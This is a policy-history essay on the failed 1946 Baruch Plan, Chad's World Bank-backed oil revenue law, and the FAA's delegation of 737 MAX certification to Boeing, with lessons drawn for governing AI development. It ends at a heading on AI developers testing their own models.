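Byrnes had started the work partly to keep atomic diplomacy inside the State Department and away from congressional committees, according to Zaidi and Dafoe. He had already offended powerful members of Congress by negotiating without them. In March President Truman chose somebody they trusted, the financier Bernard Baruch, to present American policy at the UN. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's plan and obtained the power to change it. His advisers were friends who knew little about atomic energy. Truman soon regretted the appointment and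 later attributed Baruch's conduct to a need for public recognition.

Whatever his motives, Baruch had found a real gap in the report. A warning that a country is breaking the rules is useful only if somebody acts on it, and according to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the report relied on openness and cooperation instead of immediate punishment. Baruch's deputy, John Hancock, noted after a talk with Oppenheimer that everyone had known what Germany and Japan were doing before the war and had still failed to prepare. He thought Americans would find it very hard to launch an atomic attack merely because a foreign country had broken the rules.

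In *The Baruch Plan*, his opening speech to the commission on 14 June, Baruch (1946) demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment". The treaty would fix penalties in advance for offences such as possessing a bomb or seizing one of the Authority's plants. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council, including the Soviet Union and the United States, could each veto the Council's decisions, but under the plan none could use the veto to escape these penalties.

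Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and the commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, all thought this quarrel over the veto pointless. If the Soviet Union seized a plant, punishing it would mean going to war, which the United States and its allies could do even if a Soviet veto blocked the Council from acting. The clause would have increased the UN's formal power by letting the Council vote for punishment, without changing any country's actual power or willingness to fight. Time reported that delegates who had applauded the speech were privately calling the clause "unrealistic."

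### The Soviet reply and the vote

Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed a treaty that would ban atomic weapons and require their destruction within three months. Each country would punish violations under its own law, and the veto would stay.

The two plans differed most over who would take the first risk. Baruch wanted an early survey of the world's uranium, while the United States would stop making bombs only once the control system was working. Gromyko wanted the bombs destroyed first and would discuss verification afterwards. Wallace compared the American offer to a card game in which the Soviet Union held two cards, the state of its research and the size of its uranium reserves, and the Americans were asking to see both before deciding whether to go on playing.

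Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by mid-1946 the Truman administration had lost whatever hope of agreement it had and was negotiating for propaganda purposes. The Soviet side was also concerned about appearances. In October Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist advising its delegation, warned Moscow that the Soviet Union seemed to oppose verification altogether. On 7 November the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, asked Stalin for permission to propose permanent international control with special inspection bodies, and Stalin agreed two days later.

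In December, Baruch asked the commission to include his proposals in its final report. The commission approved the report 10–0, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. In a letter to Baruch, Truman called the result a tribute to the fairness of the proposal. The vote changed nothing, because the report went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it.

### What each side would have given up

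The American armed forces were shrinking fast, and many officials thought only the bomb could deter the much larger Soviet army from invading western Europe. Others expected the American nuclear monopoly to bring diplomatic leverage. Truman risked little by negotiating, since international control was popular and he could blame Moscow if the talks failed. Baruch and his associates preferred no agreement to a compromise, because without an agreement the United States would keep its lead.

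The value of the American lead depended on how long it would last, and most officials had to rely on General Leslie Groves, the head of the wartime bomb project, for an estimate. He usually said twenty years. Two senior science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. A government that expects to keep a monopoly for twenty years will want far more in exchange for it than one that expects to keep it for four. Secrecy also hid how small the American arsenal was, even from military planners, who assumed in January 1946 that they had 196 bombs when they had about seven.

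International control would have ended much of the secrecy that gave Groves his influence, and he had tried to get his own advisers appointed instead of Lilienthal's group. This looks like bureaucratic self-interest, but Groves also signed the committee's letter recommending the report. He also seems to have believed his forecast, which rested partly on a secret effort to buy up the world's uranium.

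Regulatory capture is an even weaker explanation. Baruch shifted some mining and refining from the Authority to private industry, but the only reason Zaidi and Dafoe suggest is a possible wish to protect the industry's independence. They do not report that any mining company asked for the change, and it was not Moscow's main objection.

Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. Joining the plan would have required him to give up that programme and show foreigners where his mines and plants were, while the United States still had bombs and the aircraft to drop them. He also had reason to doubt that the Authority would be neutral, since the United States and its allies dominated the UN. Skobel'tsyn predicted that any such body would probably be American in reality. Stalin lost little by negotiating without agreeing, and the talks might embarrass the Americans and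 reveal something about their programme.

### Did Baruch spoil a workable plan?

Some accounts present 1946 as a lost opportunity. The Nuclear Museum's introduction to Acheson's letter in the *Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946) describes a chance to avoid the arms race, then Baruch's changes to the plan and the Soviet Union's rejection of it. Chace (1996), in *Sharing the Atom Bomb*, suggests that the Cold War might not have happened if Acheson had succeeded, though he blames the growing hostility between the United States and the Soviet Union more than he blames Baruch. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more causes than were necessary to produce it.

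The best evidence for a lost opportunity is the Soviet shift on inspection that autumn. A more flexible American negotiator might have tried to build on it, but Molotov wanted the inspection bodies to operate within the Security Council system, where Moscow had its veto. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway discusses the cables between Molotov and Stalin and does not think they show that either man considered an agreement possible or even desirable. In his reading, Stalin wanted to deny the Americans any political gain from their monopoly, so it made sense to criticise their plan while offering a coherent alternative.

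These cables date from October 1946 onwards, so they cannot show how Stalin would have answered the original plan in the spring, but his bomb programme was older than either version. In its first detailed attack on the Baruch Plan, *Pravda*, the Communist Party newspaper, asked why the Americans could go on making bombs during most of the transition. Acheson's committee had already said, before Baruch presented his plan, that the United States need not stop making bombs at the outset, and that the Authority could take over raw materials first, then industrial plants and finally explosives. Baruch pointed out at a meeting with military officers, recorded in Department of State files, that stages were deeply embedded in the earlier report. According to OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office, Gromyko rejected Baruch's proposals "either as a whole or in their separate parts". Many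 of those parts came from Acheson and Lilienthal.

Forty years later Gromyko wrote that he was certain Stalin would not have given up building his own bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up the American ones. A recollection that old is weak evidence alone, but it fits the other evidence. Baruch probably made an unlikely agreement less likely, but the original plan would almost certainly have failed too, because it required Stalin to reveal his secrets to a rival that would stay armed in the meantime.

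Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy could have solved this problem. Inspectors with enough access to reassure Washington would also have given it a list of Soviet targets. They think the outcome might have been different only in unlikely circumstances, such as if Stalin had died in 1945 or if the United States and the Soviet Union had already had equal forces.

### What writers on AI take from it

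Zaidi and Dafoe are somewhat encouraged by how far the plan got. If a technology frightens people enough, a radical proposal can become official policy and even win support from officials who care mainly about national power, though that support can disappear within months. They also suggest looking for allies among officials who are about to leave office. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, argued for international control to the cabinet just before he retired in September 1945, when he had little left to lose. Such allies can start a proposal, but they will not be in office to defend it. Scientists who supported international control spent much of 1946 fighting to move the American atomic programme from military to civilian control, which left them less time to examine the international plan.

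More recent writers mostly use the case to argue about how ambitious an AI agreement should be. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a powerful monopoly over superintelligent AI, and points to the International Atomic Energy Agency, a much weaker body that began work in 1957. The history supports the claim about feasibility, but a partial measure may be easier to agree on because it doesn't address the largest danger. The agency came too late to prevent the arms race that the 1946 plan was meant to prevent, and by 1959 there were more than 10,000 nuclear weapons.

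The campaign group ControlAI argues in *Cold War to Code War* that the plan failed because countries resist giving up sovereignty even when humanity would benefit, and that AI agreements should make giving it up easier. The paper also describes the loss of sovereignty in arms control as largely symbolic. That was not true for Stalin, who would have had to disclose the locations of his plants to the only country able to destroy them with atomic bombs.

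The comparison with AI is closest on the question of which country accepts controls first. If the country with the most capable models asked its rivals to open their data centres while it continued training, the rivals could repeat Wallace's criticism almost word for word. That country's leaders might also overestimate how far ahead they are, as Truman did after listening to Groves.

Other parts of the comparison are weaker. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that governments owned and paid for early atomic technology, whereas private companies develop most AI and already sell it around the world. By 1946 people had seen what an atomic bomb did to a city, but governments may have to act on AI before they get so clear a warning. A country with enough nuclear weapons to survive an attack and strike back gains little from building more, but nobody has identified a similar point for AI. Without such a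 point, the leading country would find it harder to stop.

Under the 1946 plan, an unauthorised uranium mine was itself a warning sign, because hardly anyone had an innocent reason to dig one. This is the hardest part of the plan to copy for AI, since a large data centre may be serving millions of ordinary customers. An AI treaty could instead reserve the largest training runs for an international agency, so that any other large run would be a violation. Inspectors would then have to find out what the chips in a lawful data centre were doing, and Oppenheimer and Lilienthal had hoped to make that kind of inspection unnecessary.

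## Chad's oil revenue law, 1999 to 2008

Stalin never accepted the 1946 plan, so nobody learned whether governments would have obeyed the atomic authority after joining. Chad's government did accept outside control over oil, its most valuable resource. It wrote the terms into its own law in 1999, before it had earned anything from oil, and rewrote them about two years after exports began.

In the late 1990s Chad was one of the poorest countries in the world, with an average income of about $1 a day. It had oil in the south but no coast. A group of companies led by Exxon wanted to send the oil through a pipeline more than 1,000 kilometres long to the coast of Cameroon. *Petroleum blues* (Gould and Winters, 2012) reports that Exxon refused to proceed without the World Bank, which is owned by governments and lends to poorer countries. The Bank and its private-sector arm would supply only about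 9 percent of the estimated $3.7 billion cost, but the companies wanted the Bank's protection more than its money. In theory, as *Project Financing and Political Risk Mitigation* explains, a country would hesitate to break its contracts if it could lose future Bank loans by doing so.

Rulers of many oil-exporting countries had used the income for bribery and repression, and Chad's president, Idriss Déby, had taken power in 1990 leading a rebel army. The Bank therefore made its support conditional on a law that would direct most of Chad's oil income towards reducing poverty.

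### How Chad had to divide the money

Chad's parliament passed the law in January 1999. The oil companies had to pay Chad's royalties and dividends into a Citibank account in London, which the World Bank could freeze. Loan repayments came out first, and 10 percent of the rest went into savings for future generations. Of the remaining 90 percent, the law reserved 80 percent for "priority sectors" such as health, education, infrastructure and farming. Another 15 percent went to the general budget, and 5 percent of royalties went to the oil-producing region around Doba.

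If $100 million in royalties remained after loan repayments, $10 million would go to the savings fund. Of the remaining $90 million, priority sectors would receive $72 million, the general budget $13.5 million and the producing region $4.5 million. The government could spend less than one-seventh of the total as it liked.

The law also created an oversight board, usually called the Collège, whose approval the government needed to spend the oil money. Five of the nine members came from the state: a supreme court judge, two members of parliament, the treasury director and the national director of the regional central bank. The other four represented religious groups, trade unions, human rights organisations and other non-governmental organisations (NGOs). The board had no power to enforce its findings. The Bank lent Chad a further $41.2 million to improve its budgeting and its management of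 the oil industry.

From the start, the rules did not cover taxes on the oil companies, or oil from any field beyond the first three.

### From the signing bonus to the Bank's departure

Chad found another gap in 2000. The law did not mention a $25 million signing bonus from the oil companies, so Chad could legally spend part of it on military equipment. Gould and Winters put the share at one-fifth, while *The World Bank Group Program of Support for the Chad-Cameroon Petroleum Development* (the Bank's Independent Evaluation Group, 2009) calls it "a large part". The International Monetary Fund then insisted on an audit, and the Collège helped decide how Chad would use the rest, according to *Bottom of the Barrel* (Gary and Karl, 2003).

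Déby gained influence over the Collège before much oil money arrived. Many opposition parties boycotted the 2002 election, so his supporters won 113 of the 155 seats in parliament and controlled its choice of board members. He put his brother-in-law in charge of the central bank and in 2004 chose a new head of the supreme court, which violated the constitution. The board still wrote a report that year criticizing overpriced goods and contracts awarded without competition, but it could not force the government to act.

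Oil began to flow in July 2003, about a year ahead of schedule, and the first tanker left in October. The Bank had planned for oil at $15.25 a barrel, but the price averaged $65 from 2004 to 2007. Chad's government collected almost $4.4 billion from oil between 2003 and 2008, 17 times the forecast.

Early in 2005 the government began pressing the Bank for looser terms. Soldiers were deserting that year, and civil servants went on strike over unpaid salaries. The oil minister said that the aim was not just to reach the $36 million in the savings fund but to adapt the law to "the needs of the moment", according to OGN's *Chad rejects law change objections*. On 29 December the government went ahead without the Bank's consent. The amending law, the Government of Chad's *Loi n°002/PR/06* (2006), changed the division of $100 million in royalties as follows:

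| Use | 1999 law | 2006 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Savings for future generations | $10 million | Nothing |
| Priority sectors | $72 million | $65 million |
| General budget | $13.5 million | $30 million |
| Producing region | $4.5 million | $5 million |

The amendment also made security a priority sector, along with justice, energy and local administration, and allowed ministers to change the list by decree. The government could therefore put much of the $65 million into its police and army. The new law was stricter in one respect, because it applied to every oil field in Chad.

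On 6 January 2006 the Bank suspended $124 million in loans and froze the London account. Nancy Birdsall, president of the Center for Global Development, a think tank, said that the Bank had entered the project knowing it had little leverage to enforce the agreement.

In April rebels attacked the capital, N'Djamena, and Chadian troops drove them back with French help. Later that month the oil minister threatened to halt exports unless the Bank released the account or the companies paid $125 million directly to the treasury. Mekay (2006) reported that the Bank gave way three days before the deadline.

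The World Bank (2006) announced a fuller compromise on 14 July. Chad promised to spend 70 percent of its budget on reducing poverty, to create a fund to smooth out swings in revenue, and to support the Collège, while the Bank accepted the end of the savings fund. On paper the new target was stricter than the old one, because it covered all government revenue and security spending did not count toward it. But NGOs complained that the deal had not repaired the earlier damage, according to GlobalCapital's *no oil on troubled waters*. In March 2007 the Collège stopped reporting on the government's budget allocations. Priority sectors received only about 58 percent of spending that year, mainly because military spending rose sharply.

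In 2008 the Bank asked Chad to repay its loans early. Chad paid the remaining $65.7 million on 5 September, and the Bank gave up its role in managing the oil revenue. Chad expected to earn about $1.4 billion from oil that year, according to Sudan Tribune's *World Bank cancels funding of Chadian oil pipeline* (2008), so the repayment equaled about 17 days of oil income.

### A promise made before power shifted

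A commitment problem arises when somebody would gain from making a binding promise now but will have both the motive and the power to break it later. One common version is the "obsolescing bargain". A foreign investor can demand good terms before it builds a mine or a pipeline, but cannot take the structure away afterwards, so the host government can then insist on new terms. Gould and Winters (2007), in *An Obsolescing Bargain in Chad*, use this theory to explain why the Bank had to renegotiate. A simplified version has four moves:

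1. The Bank backs the pipeline or refuses.
2. If the Bank backs it, the companies build the pipeline and start exporting oil.
3. The government keeps the revenue law or breaks it.
4. If the government breaks the law, the Bank cuts off aid or accepts a compromise.

Invented figures show how the government's best choice can change. Suppose the government values a dollar it can spend freely at $1 and a dollar the law controls at 50 cents, and the Bank can withhold aid worth $60 million a year. Under the 1999 law, $100 million of oil income is worth about $57 million to the government, which is the $13.5 million it can spend freely plus half of the $86.5 million the law controls. The table gives the government's payoffs in millions of dollars a year and the Bank's in points on an arbitrary scale.

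| Outcome | Government, with $100 million of oil income | Government, with $400 million of oil income | Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Bank refuses and there is no pipeline | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The government keeps the law | 57 | 227 | 10 |
| The government breaks the law and loses its aid | 40 | 340 | 2 |
| The government breaks the law and the Bank compromises | 100 | 400 | 4 |

Before construction, the government gains by promising to obey the law, because the alternative is no oil income. Once it earns $100 million a year, it will keep the promise if it expects to lose its aid otherwise, since obeying is worth $57 million to it and breaking the law only $40 million. At $400 million a year, it will break the law even if it is certain to lose the aid, since doing so is worth $340 million and obeying only $227 million. Breaking the law becomes the better choice at about $139 million a year. The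 Bank's threat to cut aid is also doubtful, because after a breach the Bank does better by compromising and preserving some of the spending on schools and clinics. It might back the pipeline even while expecting a breach, because it prefers a compromise to having no influence.

The World Bank had expected Chad to receive about $250 million in oil royalties and dividends from 2005 to 2008, or roughly $60 million a year. In 2008 alone, the government collected about $1.9 billion from oil, including taxes.

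The Bank also had the formal power to freeze the account, which should have given it more leverage than withholding aid. But the freeze worked only if Chad kept pumping oil and the companies kept paying into the account. The companies suspended those payments for a time at the government's request. One person told the Independent Evaluation Group that the "revenue lockbox" was made of tissue paper. A long halt in exports would have hurt the companies, which had already paid for the pipeline. Gould and Winters think that pressure from the United States and France also persuaded the Bank to settle.

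Later in 2006 Déby also renegotiated taxes with Chevron and Petronas, Exxon's two partners, and obtained another $450 million. Both companies knew that Chinese firms were willing to replace them. The project had strengthened the government that the Bank was trying to restrain, as in Acemoglu and Robinson's account of reforms that shift power.

A similar problem could arise if an AI developer that still needed permits and public money promised to accept outside control once its models became more capable, because by then it might no longer need the permits or the money.

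### Weak commitment, rebellion or poor administration

The Independent Evaluation Group rated the programme unsatisfactory. It mainly blamed a lack of government "ownership", meaning that Chad's leaders did not treat the plan as their own, and concluded that no other design would have succeeded without their commitment. This explanation is partly circular, because the clearest evidence that the leaders lacked commitment is that they broke the agreement. The group conceded that it could not judge whether their promise had been false from the beginning. They could have made it sincerely and abandoned it once oil income rose far above the forecast. But the arms purchase in 2000 and Déby's early efforts to control the Collège suggest that he would have resisted close supervision even if revenue had stayed small.

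In its reply to the evaluation, Chad's government blamed the war, saying that attacks by "Sudan-armed mercenaries" in April 2006 and February 2008 had forced it to invest massively in defence. Rebels did come close to overthrowing Déby both times. But both attacks came after the amendment, so they explain the missed spending target of 2007 better than they explain the decision to change the law. Déby had already faced mutinies and desertions in 2004 and 2005, however, which gave him an urgent reason to want more money for the army.

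Oil may have contributed to the rebellion too. Gould and Winters argue that it made control of the state more valuable and angered people whom Déby excluded from the proceeds. Déby's nephew, who had coordinated the oil project, was one of the leaders of a failed coup in March 2006. In any case, rebellion can explain why Déby wanted the money but not why the Bank could not stop him from taking it.

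Other critics thought the Bank had started too soon. The companies finished the pipeline early, while officials were still learning to manage a budget that would grow many times over. Chad built 14 hospitals and 85 health centres, but most of them lacked the staff, equipment and medicines to open. The Bank made matters worse by setting targets for how much Chad spent instead of what it achieved, which pushed ministries to spend quickly. It also assigned six successive managers in seven years to the project meant to improve Chad's handling of oil revenue.

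Weak administration explains much of this waste, but not the amendment. The Collège was short of staff, yet it found serious irregularities, and the government ignored them. Gould and Winters doubt that more money or training would have helped it. The evaluators thought that two or three more years of preparation would have made little difference. The Independent Evaluation Group's *The World Bank Group in Chad, 2010 to 2020* still lists weak public financial management among the country's main constraints.

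### What the scheme achieved

The law had some effect on spending. Priority sectors received 49 percent of spending from 2004 to 2006 and 58 percent in 2007, and about $1 billion went to health, education and rural development over those four years. Access to clean water rose from 34 percent of the population in 2000 to 48 percent in 2007. The evaluators called Chad's openness about its oil revenue "nearly unique in Africa". But over the same period, child mortality rose slightly and every major measure of governance worsened. Annual military spending grew from about $14 million in 2000 to $315 million in 2009.

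Whether the Bank did more good than harm depends on what would have happened without it. Gould and Winters argue that it helped give a brutal government the money to buy weapons. The Independent Evaluation Group replies that rising prices would almost certainly have led companies to build the pipeline anyway, perhaps a year or two later and with weaker protection for people and the environment. This is plausible, although the evaluators work for the Bank and had hindsight. Their argument also suggests that the Bank's bargaining power came partly from low oil prices and would have faded even if construction had not started.

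One part of the original bargain, the producing region's share of oil revenue, survived. Gould and Winters write that Déby cut this share, but the amended law kept it at 5 percent of royalties, and the Independent Evaluation Group found that the government continued to pay it. The region received about $110 million between 2005 and 2008, much of it for water, electricity, markets and schools, though some went on a stadium. A political party based in Doba had pressed for the share, and southern rebels had fought in the 1990s to keep oil money in the region. The savings fund had no comparable defenders because its intended beneficiaries were too young to vote or had not been born.

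## Aircraft certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

Chad's government escaped its oil law once the World Bank could no longer enforce it, but the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has always had formal power over Boeing. No American manufacturer may sell an airliner until the FAA has certified its design, and the agency can ground a model it has already approved. But it relied on Boeing employees to check most of the company's work. The FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX's flight-control software without fully understanding it. Two of the aircraft then crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

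The fullest account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation. It blames Boeing's faulty assumptions and secrecy, as well as weak FAA oversight, which it attributes to "regulatory capture". Official auditors reached less sweeping conclusions.

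### Why the FAA let manufacturers check their own aircraft

Federal law allows the FAA to delegate certification work to qualified private individuals, and the agency has done so for more than 50 years. It delegates because it has too few staff to examine everything and because a manufacturer's engineers usually know a new design better than officials do. Regulators in other countries delegate for similar reasons. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Aviation Safety* (2004) that about 13,600 people and organisations were doing the "vast majority" of the FAA's safety certification work.

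Before 2005 the FAA appointed individual engineers to act for it. Many worked for manufacturers, but each dealt regularly with an FAA official who oversaw them. In 2005 the agency created the Organization Designation Authorization programme, which let a whole company represent it. Boeing then appointed, paid and supervised its own designees, about 1,500 employees who checked its designs on the FAA's behalf. Boeing managers and advisers also stood between the designees and the FAA's engineers, partly to reduce the number of questions that reached the agency. An engineer who had worked under both systems told *The Seattle Times* that designees under the old one knew they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would, and that this check no longer existed under the new one.

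The FAA meant to delegate familiar, low-risk work and keep anything new or critical to safety. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks on the 737 MAX (32 percent) to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before the FAA approved the aircraft, Boeing had 79 of 91 tasks (87 percent). These figures don't weight tasks by importance, so they don't measure how much of the risk Boeing was judging for itself. But *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of regulators from several countries, reports that the FAA first kept and then delegated the safety documents for the new flight-control software.

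The panel counted 24 engineers in the FAA office that oversaw Boeing, only six of them senior. That was fewer than one engineer for every 60 designees, and the engineers also had their own certification work.

### What Boeing knew about MCAS and what it told the FAA

Boeing designed the 737 MAX to compete with a new, fuel-efficient Airbus. The MAX's larger engines and their position made it less stable in certain conditions. To correct this, Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that could move the horizontal stabiliser, a surface at the tail, to push the nose down without any command from the pilots. The aircraft had two sensors measuring the angle at which it met the oncoming air, but MCAS relied on only one at a time. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down unnecessarily.

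Boeing had a financial reason to play down MCAS. In December 2011 it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on each MAX if the FAA required pilots of the previous 737 to train in a simulator before flying the new one. By January 2017 Southwest had ordered 200 aircraft and held options on 191 more, so a simulator requirement could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million. According to the minutes of a 2013 Boeing meeting, if the company emphasised MCAS as a new function, "there may be a greater certification and training impact".

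The House committee found that Boeing employees, including designees, knew a good deal that most of the FAA did not:

| Date | Inside Boeing | At the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | A test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and called the result "catastrophic" | No evidence that Boeing shared the result; federal guidance assumed a response within four seconds |
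| June 2013 | Staff agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an older system, and a designee concurred | No evidence that the designee reported this decision |
| December 2015 | A designee asked whether the failure of one sensor could affect MCAS | Boeing did not pass on the question |
| March 2016 | Managers approved a redesign that let MCAS move the stabiliser further at low speeds | Test pilots knew, but the offices overseeing Boeing and pilot training did not |
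| June 2016 | After a test flight, a designee questioned whether pilots could cope with repeated activations | Boeing did not pass on the concern |
| August 2017 | Boeing found that an alert for disagreement between the two sensors did not work on most MAX aircraft | Boeing did not disclose the fault until after the first crash |

Within hours of the decision to redesign MCAS, Boeing asked the FAA's training specialists to let it remove the system from the pilots' manual. The specialists agreed without knowing that MCAS had just become more powerful. House investigators could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign and the request. Some information failed to reach the FAA partly because people within Boeing lacked it too. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, had approved the redesign but told the investigators he had not known that MCAS used a single sensor, could activate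 repeatedly or had produced the alarming result in 2012.

Other people at Boeing had seen the danger but dismissed it. In June 2016, an engineer asked whether repeated activation of MCAS was a safety problem. A colleague did not think so, except that a pilot might fight MCAS and end up with the aircraft badly out of balance. Boeing decided that MCAS did not violate any requirements and made only minor changes. No rule required designees to report such concerns to the FAA, which certified the MAX on 8 March 2017.

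In October 2018 a mechanic fitted a faulty sensor to a MAX belonging to Lion Air, an Indonesian airline. On its next flight MCAS forced the nose down, but a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit told the crew to cut electrical power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. The captain did not record this remedy in the maintenance log. The following day, 29 October, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 another false reading set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

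### Pressure on designees and on the FAA's own experts

In Boeing's 2016 survey, conducted while it was seeking approval for the MAX, 39 percent of the designees who replied perceived "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The FAA later proposed $1.25 million in penalties against Boeing for pressuring designees at its South Carolina factory, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *FAA Says Boeing Pressured Agency Designees*.

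The FAA's staff had similar complaints. In a survey that ended in February 2020, 56 percent of respondents in the certification service said that outside pressure got in the way of safety decisions. But only a quarter of the agency's safety staff took part, and they answered after the two crashes, when unhappy employees may have been more likely to reply. Boeing's survey is better evidence because it came before the crashes.

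FAA managers overruled their own staff in two disputes over Boeing designs. On the 737 MAX, fragments from an exploding engine could have cut the cable that controlled the rudder. At least 18 FAA officials, including 13 technical experts, recommended against accepting the design, but a senior manager accepted it anyway. On the 787, Boeing removed copper foil that helped protect the fuel in the wings from lightning. The FAA office overseeing Boeing rejected the change in February 2019, but the agency's management reversed the decision on appeal a week later.

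Boeing had built about 40 sets of wings without the foil before it told the FAA that the foil was missing. One FAA official thought this was a way to game the system, since Boeing could then argue that a refusal would cost it millions of dollars. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, replied that Boeing had taken a financial risk, because it could not deliver an aircraft that the agency had not approved. Both disputes suggest that Boeing could often get a more favorable answer by appealing to the experts' managers, although managers are entitled to overrule their experts and neither dispute concerned the cause of the crashes.

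The FAA's penalties gave Boeing little reason to change. In 2015 the company settled a series of enforcement cases for $12 million and faced up to $24 million more if it broke the agreement. It also promised that the two most senior people in its designee programme would not advocate for Boeing. Even the full $36 million was less than a fifth of the minimum a simulator requirement would have cost Boeing on Southwest's firm orders.

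### Capture, deception or too few engineers

Carpenter and Moss's test for capture starts from the public interest, which is unusually clear here because Congress made the FAA responsible for aircraft safety. The evidence that industry deliberately steered policy away from that interest is stronger for the growth of delegation than for the approval of MCAS.

Manufacturers pressed for wider delegation. After Congress told the FAA in 2012 to review its certification process with industry, the agency set up a committee co-chaired by Bahrami, then a regional FAA manager, and a Boeing employee who worked on the company's delegation programme. The FAA expanded delegation in response to the committee's recommendations. Three unions representing FAA staff asked managers why they wanted to change a system with such a good safety record. According to the unions' 2017 dissent, *Aircraft Certification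 "Transformation"*, the managers cited action by Congress, industry's concern that FAA involvement was delaying projects, and a lack of resources. AVweb's *FAA Doesn't Do Most Aircraft Certification Work* reports that a Boeing vice-president publicly thanked the agency for delegating more, and that manufacturers asked it to go further.

This is good evidence of intent and influence, but the FAA also lacked resources. With 24 engineers for all of Boeing, it would have had to delegate a great deal even if no company had asked. Lobbying over the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2018, which created a central office to make delegation more consistent, cannot explain the approval of MCAS, because the FAA had certified the aircraft the year before.

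The approval looks more like the result of concealment and poor communication. An international review found that Boeing had not adequately briefed regulators about MCAS, according to Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019). In February 2021 the Transportation Department's inspector general concluded in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. The process had failed because FAA guidance dealt poorly with new technology in old models, and because the agency did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. Boeing had misled or failed to inform the training specialists who took MCAS out of the manual, rather than won them over. The FAA's test pilots did know about the redesign but failed to tell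 colleagues, and Boeing was not responsible for that failure.

But delegation made it easier for Boeing to conceal bad news from the FAA, because its designees reported through the company and had no duty to pass on their doubts. Manufacturers had sought wider delegation to speed up approvals, and may not have wanted or foreseen this effect. "Regulatory capture" therefore fairly describes some of the FAA's delegation policy, and perhaps its managers' habit of siding with Boeing, but it describes the decision on MCAS poorly. Any capture would also be weak in Carpenter and Moss's sense, since few people would argue that passengers would have been safer with no certification at all.

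The strongest sign of continuing influence came after the crashes. Staff investigators for the Senate Commerce Committee concluded that, while the FAA was testing the corrected MAX, Boeing improperly influenced simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. A Republican chaired the committee, so the charge did not come only from Democrats.

### Delegation and the falling accident rate

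Defenders of delegation can point to aviation's safety record. In August 2018 the FAA announced that deaths per 100 million passengers in US commercial aviation had fallen by 95 percent in 20 years. From 2010 to 2018 US airlines had a single passenger death, even though manufacturers' employees were doing most of the certification work. AVweb's *Review Panel* reports that the Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that with adequate oversight, "the extent of delegation does not in itself compromise safety".

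American aviation's safety record is good evidence that a regulator can delegate heavily without causing frequent crashes, but weaker evidence for the form of delegation that the FAA adopted in 2005. The record leaves out both MAX crashes, which happened to foreign airlines flying an American design. Accident rates also depend on pilots, maintenance and air traffic control, and many of the aircraft flying in those years had passed certification under the older system. The House committee noted that Boeing had developed both the 787 and the 737 MAX under the new programme, and that the FAA later had to ground both. But the committee examined no other manufacturer, so its findings cannot show whether the programme was at fault or whether Boeing ran its part unusually badly.

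### Delegation at Boeing since 2019

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about systems that can change an aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command, and the agency must approve the employees they choose as new designees. These provisions directly address the secrecy around MCAS, but they leave designees on the manufacturer's payroll. The law also required an outside review of Boeing's safety culture. The FAA's *Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Office* page says that the agency appointed the reviewers in January 2023 and they reported in February 2024.

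The FAA had also taken back the final check that each finished aircraft is safe to fly, for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. From September 2025, its inspectors and Boeing's did the checks in alternate weeks, which let the agency compare their results. The two groups reached similar findings, so in July 2026 the FAA allowed Boeing to resume all of these checks (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*). The comparison was a sensible trial, though Boeing's inspectors knew the FAA was watching and may have taken more care than they will later.

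Final checks would not have caught the flaw in MCAS, because it was in the approved design and every correctly built aircraft had it. Taking work back from a company does not guarantee safety either. The FAA was still doing the final checks on every new MAX in January 2024, when a panel flew off one in mid-flight. The agency then limited Boeing's MAX production to 38 a month, and by the summer of 2026 it had raised the limit to 47. *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 20 October 2026 that the agency had approved the MAX 10 after years of delay, and that the approval triggered new safety requirements for the whole MAX fleet.

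It is uncertain whether the FAA would now notice another problem like MCAS. In a 2021 audit, the inspector general made 14 recommendations, all of which the FAA accepted, but warned that it was unclear whether the agency's oversight could identify future high-risk problems at Boeing.

### AI developers that test their own models

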